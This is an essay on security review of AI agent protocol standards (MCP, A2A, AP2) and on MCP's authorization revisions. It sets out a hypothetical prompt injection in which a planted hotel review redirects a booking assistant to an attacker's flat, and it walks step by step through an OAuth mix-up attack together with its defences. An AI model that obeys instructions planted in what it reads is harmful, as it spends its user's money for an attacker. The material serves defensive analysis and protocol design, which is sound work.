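# Security review in the making of AI agent communication and payment standards

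## What security review of a protocol standard involves

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task for someone and works out its own steps, such as which tools to call, which other programs to ask for help, and when to spend money. To do so, it exchanges messages with software that other companies wrote. A protocol is the set of rules for such an exchange, and a specification is the document that defines the protocol's messages and how each side must behave. A specification that many companies build to works as a standard, whether or not an official body has approved it. Security review is any organised attempt to find out how someone could attack a specification, before or after its publication. It can range from one expert reading a draft over a weekend to years of mathematical analysis.

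### One hotel booking

Suppose a traveller asks her assistant to find, book and pay for three nights in a Lisbon hotel for no more than €600.

The assistant needs the user's calendar and a list of hotels, which are held by outside services. It requests both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. Because the calendar is private, the assistant also uses OAuth, an older standard that lets a user allow one program to act on her account with another service without sharing her password. An authorization server gets her consent and issues the assistant an access token, a credential that lets whoever holds it make requests within stated limits, such as reading the calendar but not deleting from it.

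After picking a hotel, the assistant hands the reservation to the hotel's booking agent. Agent2Agent (A2A) is the protocol agents use to find each other and hand over tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send the agent work. For the payment, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates a signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy, so that the hotel and the card company can check the purchase against it. The signature is made with a secret key, and others can check it but not forge it. According to its documentation, AP2 is an extension to A2A, so the payment record can be sent with the booking.

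*Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes a similar booking, for a restaurant table in Shenzhen. The paper is the personal view of a participant in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the core protocols of the internet. Its open questions also apply to the hotel booking: how the booking agent gets the diner's credentials, how much it may learn about her, how a card issuer's second login step works when an agent is paying, and when a human has to confirm.

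The companies that wrote the three agent protocols have all handed them to outside organizations. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, according to its product chief in DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* announced the protocol's transfer to that foundation about a year later. Google's A2A went first to the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and then to the Agentic AI Foundation. AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. PYMNTS reported in April 2026 that a payments working group there would review AP2 and develop it further.

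| Protocol | Its part in the booking | First publisher and date | Present host |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Requests to the calendar and the hotel search | Anthropic, November 2024 | Agentic AI Foundation, since December 2025 |
| A2A | Handing the reservation to the hotel's agent | Google, April 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 |
| AP2 | Signed record of what the traveller agreed to buy | Google, September 2025 | FIDO Alliance, since April 2026 |

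### Design flaws, loose rules and bugs

A design flaw is a weakness that is present even when everyone follows the specification exactly. The *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2025) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, gives two examples. JSON modules let a web page load a file of plain data, but under the initial proposal an adversary could replace the data with code that would run without the user knowing, so the designers added a safeguard. Content Security Policy lets a site limit what its pages may load, but its violation reports allowed one site to infer where another had redirected a visitor. The working group eventually made the policy less specific after a redirect.

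Other weaknesses come from rules that are optional or ambiguous. In a specification, implementers have to obey a rule marked MUST, may depart from a SHOULD for good reason, and can ignore a MAY. If a protective measure is only a SHOULD or a MAY, a product can leave it out and still conform. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) reproduces an old example from email, a rule that mail programs SHOULD NOT copy the full list of recipients into a message's headers because that can expose people on blind copy. The rule comes with an admission that programs often break it and that nobody can enforce it.

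An implementation bug is a mistake in one company's code. If the hotel's server checks the signature on the payment record and then ignores the result, the hotel's software has to be fixed without any change to the specification.

A skilled reviewer with a clear idea of the attacker can find a design flaw from the text alone. Optional rules are even easier to find, by searching for the word SHOULD, but harder to judge, because the reviewer has to guess which ones implementers will skip under a deadline. Reviewers can't find implementation bugs by reading the text, and often there is no code yet. They can, however, press authors to point out where an implementation mistake would be dangerous, as W3C recommends in its questionnaire.

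### From charter to published standard

How strict a review is depends on who owns the specification. A standards body is an organisation with formal, published rules for writing specifications, such as the IETF, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or, despite its name, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A consortium is a group of companies that develops a specification under its own membership rules. The Agentic AI Foundation and the FIDO Alliance are consortia in this sense, and their members decide how much review to require. Contributors propose a change to MCP in a document called a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and maintainers decide on it.

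Review can begin with a working group's charter, which defines what the group will and won't cover. If the charter omits, for example, how the traveller takes back authority she has given, the group may never address it. W3C has expert groups for concerns that apply to all its work. W3C's *Horizontal Groups* lists five as of June 2026, including one for security. These groups review charters as well as specifications, and may look at proposals from outside W3C.

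Security problems are easiest to fix while the specification is still a draft. Reviewers at this stage want a threat model, which is a statement of what the protocol protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Onofri (2026), who works on security at W3C, wrote on a W3C mailing list that an explicit threat model speeds up reviews.

The IETF requires a Security Considerations section in every RFC, its name for a published document. Rescorla and Korver wrote the guide to these sections, RFC 3552, because earlier ones had been "relatively weak". Authors must state which attacks are out of scope and why, which are in scope, and which of those the protocol does and does not prevent. They have to consider at least eavesdropping, replay (recording a valid message and sending it again, so that the traveller pays twice), the insertion, deletion and modification of messages, and the man in the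 middle, an attacker who sits between two parties and poses as each to the other. They must also identify ways an attacker could make the service unavailable. If the protocol runs over an encrypted connection, they must specify what protection they expect from it, and they cannot assume there is a firewall.

A protocol does not have to withstand every attack to meet the requirement. An author can describe a vulnerability honestly and leave it unfixed, although Rescorla and Korver add that the IETF's steering group will generally refuse a standard that lacks strong authentication.

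W3C has a questionnaire of 22 questions for authors to work through early, while they can still change a design without breaking things people already use. Most of the questions concern browsers, including device sensors, private browsing and what a site can learn about a visitor's assistive technology. For a protocol between a hotel's agent and a traveller's, many of the answers would presumably be "not applicable". In the last question, authors can say what the questionnaire should have asked. The questionnaire is published as a note, which W3C has not formally endorsed.

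Expert review before approval works differently in the two bodies. At the IETF, the Security Directorate typically reviews each draft during Last Call, the final period for public comment, and again before the steering group meets. Working groups can ask for an earlier review, and the IETF has a separate panel of cryptographers for drafts that need closer cryptographic review. According to the IETF, the directorate has about fifty reviewers for about twenty documents a month. The reviewers' main job is to show the area directors, the senior volunteers who sit on the steering group, which documents need their attention; improving the documents is secondary. Verdicts range from "Ready" to "Not ready". A verdict cannot block a document by itself, but it may persuade a member of the steering group to do so. In March 2026, Lonvick (2026) rated a draft on proxy configuration "Ready with Issues",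 asking for a threat model and doubting that the design could resist a man-in-the-middle attack. Last Call is a late stage for such a substantial objection, especially twenty-three years after RFC 3552.

W3C's reviewers have more formal power and, it seems, less time. Under W3C's *Document Review*, a specification cannot advance to Candidate Recommendation, the stage before final approval, until its working group shows that it has had wide review. The security group can attach a "needs-resolution" label to a problem, and the working group may not remove it. If the working group proceeds without resolving the problem, W3C staff assess the dispute, and the security group can file a formal objection for the W3C Council to decide. But a working group that gets no answer to its review request is free to proceed, and W3C warns that reviewers may not find anyone available within two weeks. For some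 years W3C had no dedicated security group. Its *Web Security Interest Group* had closed by October 2019, and the *PROPOSED Security Interest Group Charter* for its successor dates from 2024. In the meantime, W3C staff arranged community reviews on request.

Outside these procedures, a group can commission an audit from a security firm. Auditors usually examine code as well as text, so they can catch implementation bugs, but the client decides what they examine. In formal analysis, analysts build a precise model of a protocol and use it to construct a mathematical proof or search for attacks. Researchers did this for TLS 1.3, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, before its adoption. Formal analysis can find attacks that no reader would spot, but it covers only what the analysts put in the model. A model of the payment record's signatures would probably assume that the traveller's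 assistant signs what she wants.

Trial implementation also tests the text. If two teams build from the same sentence and their programs cannot communicate, the sentence was ambiguous. A conformance test checks that an implementation does what the specification requires, which helps catch bugs and skipped mandatory rules. It does not show that the specification is safe, because a product that faithfully implements a flawed design will pass.

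After publication, review depends on outsiders reporting what they find. CADE's *W3C publishes draft policy for reporting security vulnerabilities in standards* dates the first draft of W3C's present policy to 30 June 2026. In the August version, W3C (2026) commits to acknowledging a report within three business days and aims to verify it within fifteen working days. The policy covers flaws in the specifications but not bugs in software. A confirmed flaw in a finished standard can lead to a published correction, a revised standard or a new document. If the working group has disbanded, W3C staff decide what to do. Companies that have already shipped the old version then have to change their products themselves.

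### What agents change

Rescorla and Korver write that internet protocols are usually designed on the assumption that an attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove, alter or forge messages, but that the computers at either end have not been compromised. Encryption and signatures are meant to protect messages from this kind of attacker.

An agent fits this picture badly because it acts on text, much of which comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a guest review in the hotel search tells AI assistants that all bookings for those dates have moved to another property. The assistant treats this as part of its task and books the attacker's flat for €590. The connection was encrypted, the access token was genuine and covered the search, the request carried the assistant's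 valid signature, nobody altered it on the way, and the price was under the limit. A correctly signed message can still carry out an attacker's wish, because the signature is evidence only of which program sent the message, not of why it was sent.

A protocol designer might say the assistant was not "compromised", since nobody broke into it and its code ran as written, but the traveller would say it was. IETF participants had noticed a more general form of this problem and described it in two drafts, both now expired. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* called the 2003 threat model still valid but no longer sufficient alone, and *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* proposed extending it to compromised and malicious endpoints.

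Delegation makes the reviewer's job harder still. When the FIDO Alliance took up agent payments, PPC Land wrote that existing models of authentication and authorisation assume a person acting directly. In the hotel booking, the traveller authorises her assistant, the assistant instructs the hotel's agent, and that agent may pass part of the work to somebody else's. Reddy, Sarker and Yao (2026) list requirements for such a chain in *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements*, a proposal to the IETF that lapsed in November 2026. No agent may pass on more authority than it received, every agent must be able to tell who originally authorised the task, and each must be able to verify cryptographically that the chain leads back to that person. In the hotel booking, meeting these requirements depends on MCP, OAuth, A2A and AP2 together. Different groups maintain these standards, and someone reviewing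 one has to take the others largely on trust. Edwards (2026), who heads two companies with a stake in the field, considers delegation and agent identity its least settled part, with many competing approaches and no clear winner (*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*).

A perfect chain of delegation would not have protected the traveller, because the assistant was authorised to book. Reddy and colleagues do not name prompt injection in any of their requirements. The two closest requirements are a checkpoint, where an agent stops, explains the likely consequences and asks for authorisation, and error messages for an intermediary program that refuses requests with unintended or irreversible effects.

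Rescorla and Korver thought it "extraordinarily difficult" to protect against an attack once one end has been compromised, but they thought protocol designers could still limit the damage, as the €600 ceiling does. A tighter limit would do more. If the signed record had named the hotel, the attacker's flat would have failed the check. But then the traveller would have had to choose the hotel herself, which was half of what she wanted an assistant for. Asking her to confirm at the end might not help, because W3C warns in its questionnaire that every added permission prompt makes users more likely to ignore all of them. She may also be unavailable to confirm, since version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released when it gave the protocol to FIDO, allows an agent to pay in the user's absence on instructions she approved beforehand.

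A specification could reasonably leave prompt injection to whoever builds the assistant, since no message format can separate the traveller's wishes from a planted instruction once the assistant has confused the two. Under RFC 3552, the specification would then have to state that the attack is out of scope, and why.

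## Why protocols are published before their security is settled

When an attack on a protocol succeeds, the protocol's publisher often doesn't bear the loss. If a planted hotel review sends the traveller's €590 to an attacker, she, her card company or the hotel will probably lose the money. The publishers of MCP, A2A and AP2 might be somewhat embarrassed. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that incentives like these cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings.

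### Anderson's argument

Anderson began with disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless and widespread fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. In a later survey, Anderson and Moore treat misaligned incentives and externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) as the foundations of the economics of security.

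The other half of the argument explains why companies ship early. A network becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, which attracts still more users. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and users who have built on one product find it expensive to switch. These effects tend to produce one dominant firm and give early entrants a large advantage. Anderson concluded that shipping a product "on Tuesday" and getting it right "by version 3" is rational in many such markets.

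An early entrant also needs other companies to build on its product. Mandatory security makes those developers' work harder, so companies competing to establish a platform tend to make security optional and leave the burden to users. Buyers don't correct this because they usually can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security.

Anderson was writing about companies that sell software, whereas anyone can implement the agent protocols for free. A protocol's sponsor therefore has to gain in some other way, such as by selling models, cloud services or payment services to people who use the protocol. That probably makes the reward for being early harder to measure, but the need to win over developers is just as strong.

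### An illustrative decision

Suppose a sponsor can publish a specification now or after a six-month security review. The figures here are invented. Publishing now is worth $30 million to the sponsor. A serious attack would cost $400 million in total, and review would cut the chance of one from 30% to 10%. The sponsor would bear 10% of any loss.

| | Publish now | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being early | $30 million | $0 |
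| Expected loss to everyone | $120 million | $40 million |
| Sponsor's share of that loss | $12 million | $4 million |
| Net result for the sponsor | +$18 million | −$4 million |
| Net result for everyone together | −$90 million | −$40 million |

Review reduces expected losses by $80 million, but only $8 million of that saving goes to the sponsor, and the review would cost the sponsor $30 million. The sponsor therefore publishes without it, which leaves everyone, taken together, $50 million worse off.

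In general, the sponsor gains by waiting only if its share of the losses, multiplied by the expected saving, exceeds the value of being early. If being early is worth 30 and the expected saving is 80, the break-even share is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. The sponsor's share includes lost customers and damage to its reputation as well as legal liability, so a well-known company might bear more of the losses than its contracts suggest.

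Joint ownership can also make waiting worthwhile. If four companies own the specification together, divide the $30 million between them and each bear 10% of the losses, review saves the group $32 million. This is a reason to include banks and merchants in a payments consortium, provided they have a real say in when it publishes.

### Too few reviewers

The example assumes that six months is enough for a competent review. If the reviewers are busy and the delay stretches to a year, the cost of waiting might double to $60 million, and the break-even share would rise to 75%. The break-even share would also rise to 75% if the review took six months but found only half as much.

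The IETF's Security Directorate consists of the chairs of the security working groups and what one set of IETF slides calls "willing alumni". *Secdir Statistics IETF 123* (Kivinen, 2025) lists 302 reviews between July 2024 and July 2025. Reviewers completed 155 on time and 70 late, 26 were still open, and 51 were never done. In 43 of the 225 completed reviews, the reviewer found issues beyond minor corrections or rated the document not ready. At the same rate, the 51 missing reviews would have produced about ten more substantive objections.

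Meanwhile the IETF is receiving more drafts. Counting all subjects, not only agents, it received 387 new drafts in fifteen weeks of autumn 2024, 481 in the same weeks of 2025, and 733 in the nineteen weeks to mid-March 2026. The weekly average rose from about 26 in the first period to about 39 in the last. But the Security Directorate does most of its work at Last Call, and there were 74 Last Calls in the last period, compared with 77 in the first, which was four weeks shorter. So up to March 2026 the extra load fell mainly on the people who read drafts earlier, in working groups and on mailing lists. Many of them are presumably the same experts.

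AI is part of the reason. At the IETF's plenary in Vienna in July 2026, according to the IETF's transcript (2026), Martin Thomson complained of a flood of "AI slop" and said the organisation's old defences against unproductive work no longer sufficed. Muhammad Usama Sardar pointed out that one command can now produce a draft, but somebody still has to work out what it means, so effort shifts from authors to reviewers. In an earlier mailing-list thread, *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, a participant described AI-generated drafts receiving AI-generated reviews. AI might also relieve the shortage. The IETF's chair, Roman Danyliw, told the plenary that working group chairs had begun to trade methods for using it, but that the leadership had not yet organised that discussion well enough.

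More hours of review wouldn't make up for a lack of expertise in agents. Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the IETF's guide to security considerations, told the plenary that the IETF has little historical expertise in the subject and is in "a weak position to evaluate which work is real". He and Thomson thought the leadership had scheduled sessions on agent standards too early. Three of the five sessions on possible new work at that meeting concerned agents, according to the IETF chair's report (2026).

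### Competing venues

A sponsor that dislikes the pace of one standards group can often go to another. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the telecommunications agency ITU-T among the bodies working on AI standards, and says new efforts seem to appear almost weekly. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) surveys 18 agent communication protocols. Global Chat, a vendor, counted eleven proposals at the IETF for how agents should find and deal with websites (*The IETF has 11 competing agent discovery drafts*, 2026).

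I would discount these counts somewhat, because anyone can submit a draft to the IETF and most drafts never become standards. The proposal that Global Chat called the front-runner was two days from expiry. In July 2026 the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed twelve documents related to one proposed group, two of which were versions of the same idea under the same title. Not all the specifications compete, either. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes MCP and A2A as complementary, and Flanagan found less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than she thought readers would expect.

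Still, having several venues gives the reviewers at each one less influence. Anderson described something similar in the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of products. Vendors paid for their own evaluations, so they had a motive to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. A sponsor could choose a venue for its protocol in the same way, though I know of no document in which one admits to it. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs a security study group at ITU-T, gave a milder example at the Vienna plenary when he urged the IETF to speed up because some participants would otherwise leave to develop their work elsewhere.

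Competition also divides authority over the protocols among organisations. According to the IETF's minutes (2026) of the session on agent protocols, the chairs thought a new group could refer to A2A and MCP and coordinate with the people working on them, but could not direct that work. If the group's reviewers found a flaw in A2A, they would have to persuade another organisation to fix it.

### Products built on the draft

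Once companies sell products that use a draft, acting on a reviewer's objection becomes expensive. Suppose a reviewer finds that the hotel's agent should demand a proof that current assistants don't send. Requiring the proof would stop old assistants from booking, but making it optional would let an attacker behave like an old assistant. Somebody has to pay for upgrades on both sides. The companies with the most customers on the old version have the most to lose from the change, and they are often the members whose votes or engineers the group most needs.

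A protocol published early can also become the starting point for later standards. In a proposed IETF charter circulated in January 2026, Raggett (2026) anticipated that the working group would base its design on existing protocols such as A2A, which Google had published only nine months earlier. There are good practical reasons to start from something that works, but a design choice made before any formal review can then pass into the formal standard unless someone argues against it.

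"Right by version 3" depends on people moving to version 3. That might take an afternoon for a program on one company's servers, but a protocol may require thousands of independent organisations to move, and some of them no longer have the engineer who set up the first version. The internet's main encryption protocol was released and repaired for years before its designers tried analysing a new version ahead of release. *Beyond Message Passing* already finds technical debt in agent protocols (shortcuts that save time now but take more work to undo later) and attributes it to rapid development.

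### The case for publishing early

None of this shows that a sponsor should wait until reviewers are satisfied. Reviewers may not turn up until there is something to use, so a popular protocol with known faults may well get scrutinized much faster than an unused one. According to an IETF write-up, a proposal on authentication for BFD, a protocol that routers use to notice failed connections, stopped attracting significant reviews because the major vendors weren't interested in implementing it. The working group eventually decided that it needed implementation experience first, and changed its goal from a proposed standard to an experimental document.

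Use also reveals problems that a reviewer can't find by reading the specification. A traveller who is asked to confirm each purchase may, by the fourth day, confirm everything without reading it, or half of all developers may misunderstand the same paragraph.

A slow standards body also risks irrelevance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs, outpaced OSI, a rival set of network standards from slower formal bodies, and warns that standards can't be retrofitted once companies' own practices are entrenched. SET, a 1990s card-payment protocol with elaborate security, failed because hardly anyone adopted it. Andrew Campling told the IETF plenary that the agent sessions that Thomson and Rescorla thought premature would have been better with another few meetings' preparation, but that nobody would have cared by then. The IETF's speed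 came up in its 2026 community survey as a persistent, unresolved concern.

If an open protocol is delayed, proprietary ones may fill the gap, and they may be worse. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) warns that dominant companies may push proprietary protocols that split the field, while open standards spread more slowly. Anderson's example of a proprietary design was Microsoft Passport, a single login for many websites. It kept every user's credit card details in one place, and participating sites could not run their own login server. Outsiders can at least read a flawed open specification and propose a correction.

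If six more months of use were worth $60 million to the public, on top of the sponsor's $30 million, the total benefit of publishing early would exceed the $80 million expected saving from review by $10 million. Review also helps only if people adopt the reviewed version. If there were a 70% chance that an equally risky rival would take the whole market during the wait, the expected saving would fall from $80 million to $24 million.

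I think the case for early publication is much stronger than the case for early deployment. A sponsor can publish a draft with a threat model, invite attacks on it and let a few companies try it with small sums. It will learn most of what developers misunderstand, but not how determined criminals behave, because the trial gives them little to steal. The sponsor also can't stop a stranger from building a product on the draft and selling it.

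### Telling good reasons from bad

A sponsor that rushes out a protocol for bad reasons will give the same explanations as one with good reasons, so those explanations have to be checked against what the sponsor did. If it says it feared a rival, there should have been a rival with users or at least a launch date. If it says it published to learn, one would expect it to have said what it didn't know, limited what people could do with the first version, and set aside time and money for changes that break compatibility.

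The faults found in a protocol's first year of use also help show whether early release was justified. If most of them come from human behaviour or odd combinations of products, the sponsor could not have found them by waiting, and early release worked as its defenders claim. But if they are missing checks that a competent reader using RFC 3552 would have spotted in a week, "we learned from use" is a poor excuse. It would also help to know how many installations were still running the flawed version a year after the fix, since even an easy fix does little good if few people install it.

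Anderson's explanation needs its own test, because a sponsor may publish early out of optimism, and would then do so even if it bore every loss. In his cash machine example, the machines did much the same job in each country, but the rules on who paid for fraud differed, and the fraud differed with them. A similar comparison would be possible if two countries or two card networks adopted the same agent payment protocol with different rules on who pays for a bad purchase. Their fraud figures would be better evidence than a sponsor's statements about its motives.

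## The Model Context Protocol: authorization added after release

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 without rules on authorization. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification left those rules for a later version and invited developers to help shape them. In MCP, the client is the part of an assistant that makes requests, and the server is the program that answers them, such as the one that provides access to the traveller's calendar. Until the rules were added, a client and a server could agree on their own authorization scheme.

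Four versions followed, in March, June and November 2025 and in July 2026. Each changed the authorization rules but left authorization itself optional. A server that supports authorization and works over the web SHOULD follow the rules. A server that runs as a local program on the user's own computer SHOULD NOT, and finds its credentials on that computer instead. (Whether MCP should start such programs at all is a separate dispute.)

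### March 2025: one server with two jobs

The March 2025 Model Context Protocol specification adopted OAuth 2.1, an IETF draft that tightens OAuth 2.0. In the usual OAuth exchange, the user consents in a browser, the authorization server sends the assistant a short-lived authorization code, and the assistant swaps the code for an access token. The specification required PKCE, a safeguard that prevents anyone who intercepts the code from using it without a secret the assistant created. The assistant sends a scrambled version of the secret with the request for consent and reveals the original only when it swaps the code.

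To find the authorization server, the assistant had to take the MCP server's web address, remove everything after the domain name, and look there for the login and token pages. This was a problem because the specification allowed a separate authorization server, but the rule in effect put both servers on one domain.

Eight days later, Aaron Parecki objected in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (2025). Parecki works on OAuth standards at the IETF and is employed by Okta, which sells authorization servers. OAuth distinguishes the authorization server, which Parecki calls a "token factory", from the resource server, which holds the data and only has to check tokens. The March text did not clearly separate the two. Developers were complaining that anyone who wanted to offer a calendar to assistants would also have to build a login system.

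A company could connect its existing login system to an MCP server, but the arrangement was awkward. The MCP server would obtain a token from the company's authorization server, store it, and issue the assistant a second token tied to the first. Each such MCP server then held credentials for another service, so a break-in at the MCP server could expose that service too.

Parecki proposed that the MCP server publish a small file naming the authorization servers it trusts. The IETF had a specification for such a file, Protected Resource Metadata. Work on it started in 2016, but the OAuth working group did not adopt it until 2023, and it became RFC 9728 on 23 April 2025. Only a draft was therefore available when the March text was written. Parecki also wanted the assistant's token to work only at the MCP server and not at the company's ordinary programming interface, so that a leaked token would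 give access to less.

An expert was able to describe the fault within eight days, so its discovery is hard to attribute to experience of using the protocol. But early publication may have helped experts find it by giving them a popular protocol to argue about. When the corrected version came out in June, Parecki (2025) thanked nine contributors by name and apologised to any he had missed, since the threads were "extremely long".

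### June 2025: tokens for one server only

The June 2025 Model Context Protocol specification classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and required them to publish the metadata file defined in RFC 9728. If an assistant sends a request without a token, the MCP server refuses it and returns the file's location. The assistant reads in the file which authorization server to use, then goes to that server for consent. A company can therefore keep its existing authorization server, and the MCP server no longer has to issue tokens.

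The June revision also fixed a more direct flaw. The March rules required a server to check that a token was valid, but no MCP rule required it to check which server the token was for. Suppose the traveller's employer uses one authorization server for her calendar and a dozen other tools, and an attacker controls one of those tools. Her assistant sends that tool a genuine token. The tool presents the token to the calendar server, which accepts it if it checks only that the token is valid.

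The remedy was RFC 8707, which has the assistant name the server it wants to use when it asks for a token. The authorization server writes that name into the token as its "audience", and every MCP server must reject tokens that name a different server. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list, the purpose is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The protection depends on the authorization server, because one that ignores the name will issue a token without the restriction. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls confusion over audiences the most common exploit in production.

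Two further rules deal with servers that pass requests along. An MCP server must get its own token for another service rather than forward the assistant's, because that service could accept the forwarded token as proof of a check that nobody made. Some MCP servers relay requests to an outside service under one fixed identity for all their clients. An attacker could register a new client with such a server and exploit consent that the user had given for a different client. The server must now ask for the user's consent to each new client before it contacts the outside service.

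### November 2025: assistants that nobody has met

An assistant needs a client ID before an authorization server will deal with it. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers the program in advance, but an MCP user may connect any assistant to any server without prior arrangement. The first two versions of MCP to include OAuth therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the assistant sends its details to a public address that requires no login and receives an ID. Parecki had pointed out in April that this leaves no record linking the assistant to its developer, and a later post on the Model Context Protocol blog added that anyone could flood the authorization server's database with registrations.

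The November version added Client ID Metadata Documents, which Carleton and Parecki had proposed in SEP-991. The client ID is a web address where the developer publishes a description of the assistant, and the authorization server fetches that description when needed. An impostor would have to control the developer's website to change the description. The IETF has not finished the underlying standard. Parecki and Smith (2026) published its latest draft, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, on 2 November 2026, and MCP's July 2026 version cites an earlier draft.

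The November version also lets assistants ask for permissions in stages, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An assistant might start with permission to read the traveller's calendar and ask for permission to change it only when it has a hotel booking to add. Someone who steals the first token can then read the traveller's appointments but not change them. Dissanayaka explains that the November version also made the stronger form of PKCE compulsory.

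### The mix-up attack

None of these changes stopped the mix-up attack, which researchers had identified in OAuth by 2016. Emily Lauber, a Microsoft product manager who led an MCP working group on the problem, describes the attack in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*. It works on the traveller's calendar.

Suppose an attacker sets up an authorization server and an MCP server that offers hotel deals matched to a traveller's free dates. The traveller's calendar has a separate, honest authorization server.

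1. The traveller connects her assistant to the hotel-deals server, which names the attacker's authorization server as the place to get permission.
2. The assistant opens her browser at that authorization server. The request contains the assistant's client ID, the return address for the answer, and the scrambled PKCE secret.
3. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the calendar's honest authorization server and copies those details into a new request. To the honest server, the request looks like an ordinary one from the assistant.
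4. The traveller sees the genuine consent page for her calendar. She expected the hotel service to look at her dates, so she agrees.
5. The honest server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code.
6. The assistant believes that the code came from the attacker's server, because that is where it started. It sends the code there, along with the original PKCE secret, to exchange them for a token.
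7. The attacker takes both to the honest server and receives a token for the traveller's calendar.

PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the assistant itself sends the attacker the secret. The audience restriction from June does not prevent it either, because the attacker wants to use the token at the calendar, where it is valid. The attacker can then give the assistant a working token for the hotel-deals server, so the traveller gets her deals and notices nothing.

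An OAuth client that uses only one authorization server isn't vulnerable, but an MCP assistant uses many, often choosing them at run time based on information from a server it has just connected to for the first time. Lauber adds that AI coding tools make convincing fakes easier to produce.

One of the two established defences is for the assistant to use a different return address for each authorization server, so that a code from the calendar's server can't pass for one from the attacker's. Client ID Metadata Documents make this impractical, because the developer publishes one fixed list of return addresses for every authorization server. MCP adopted these documents in November 2025 as a better way to identify assistants, but didn't require the other defence until eight months later.

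The second defence is RFC 9207, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett. It adds a field called "iss", short for issuer, in which an authorization server identifies itself when it sends back a code. In step 2, the assistant records the name of the server it is about to use, which is the attacker's. In step 5, the honest server includes its own name with the code. The assistant compares the two names character by character, finds that they differ, and discards the code, so step 6 never happens.

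The honest server can send its name unsigned because its answer goes to the assistant through the traveller's browser, and an attacker who could alter the answer there could already read the code without a mix-up. An attacker could instead try to claim the honest server's name at the start. To prevent this, the assistant takes the name from the authorization server's published metadata and must check that it matches the address where it found the metadata. In 2016, researchers formally proved that the check works. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett published RFC 9207 in March 2022, more than two and a half years before MCP's first release, so a reviewer of the March 2025 text could have asked for it.

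### July 2026: six authorization proposals

MCP adopted the check through SEP-2468, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, which Lauber (2026) drafted in March 2026. Five other SEPs on authorization entered the same version. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* matches each to the failure it prevents.

| Proposal | Change | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-2468 | The assistant checks the issuer's name before it sends the code | Mix-up attacks |
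| SEP-2352 | The assistant keeps separate credentials for each authorization server and registers again if a service moves to a new one | Sending one server's credentials to another |
| SEP-837 | The assistant declares what type of program it is when it registers | Authorization servers rejecting desktop programs as if they were websites |
| SEP-2207 | Instructions for renewing access through refresh tokens | Developers improvising their own methods |
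| SEP-2350 | A request for more permissions includes the earlier ones | Losing permissions already granted |
| SEP-2351 | A clearer rule on where to find an authorization server's metadata | Programs looking in different places |

Only the first two deal directly with attacks. The other four mostly fix connections that fail or behave differently between products, and developers probably needed real deployments to discover some of these problems. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes all six as long-established OAuth practice applied to MCP. The official change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the issuer check under "Minor changes".

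The defence still has a gap. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an assistant to check an issuer's name if it receives one, but only recommends that authorization servers send it. If the name is missing, the assistant checks the metadata of the server it started with and rejects the response only if that metadata states that the server sends its name. In a mix-up attack, the attacker controls that server and can leave the statement out. If the calendar's honest server doesn't send its name, the assistant proceeds and the attack succeeds.

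Lauber chose SHOULD because many authorization servers don't yet send the field, and a strict rule would have broken their connections. The maintainers expect to require the field in a later version. According to the November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they moved the next version from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, so the stricter rule can't take effect until five years after RFC 9207 was published.

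Tigera, which sells software for controlling agents, lists problems that all six proposals leave open. For example, two hundred agents running behind one application share a single client identity, and a token that lets an agent use a tool doesn't determine whether the agent should use it for a particular purpose. The planted hotel review from the Lisbon booking would work just as well under the July rules, because the assistant had the right token from the right server.

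### Who approves a change

The maintainers made the first two rounds of authorization changes before MCP had a formal process. They introduced one in July 2025, and their announcement said the old arrangements had suited a small team but were showing their limits. Anyone could now submit a SEP. Maintainers looked after particular components, Core Maintainers guided the specification, and Lead Maintainers had the final say. The Core and Lead Maintainers planned to meet every two weeks and publish their notes.

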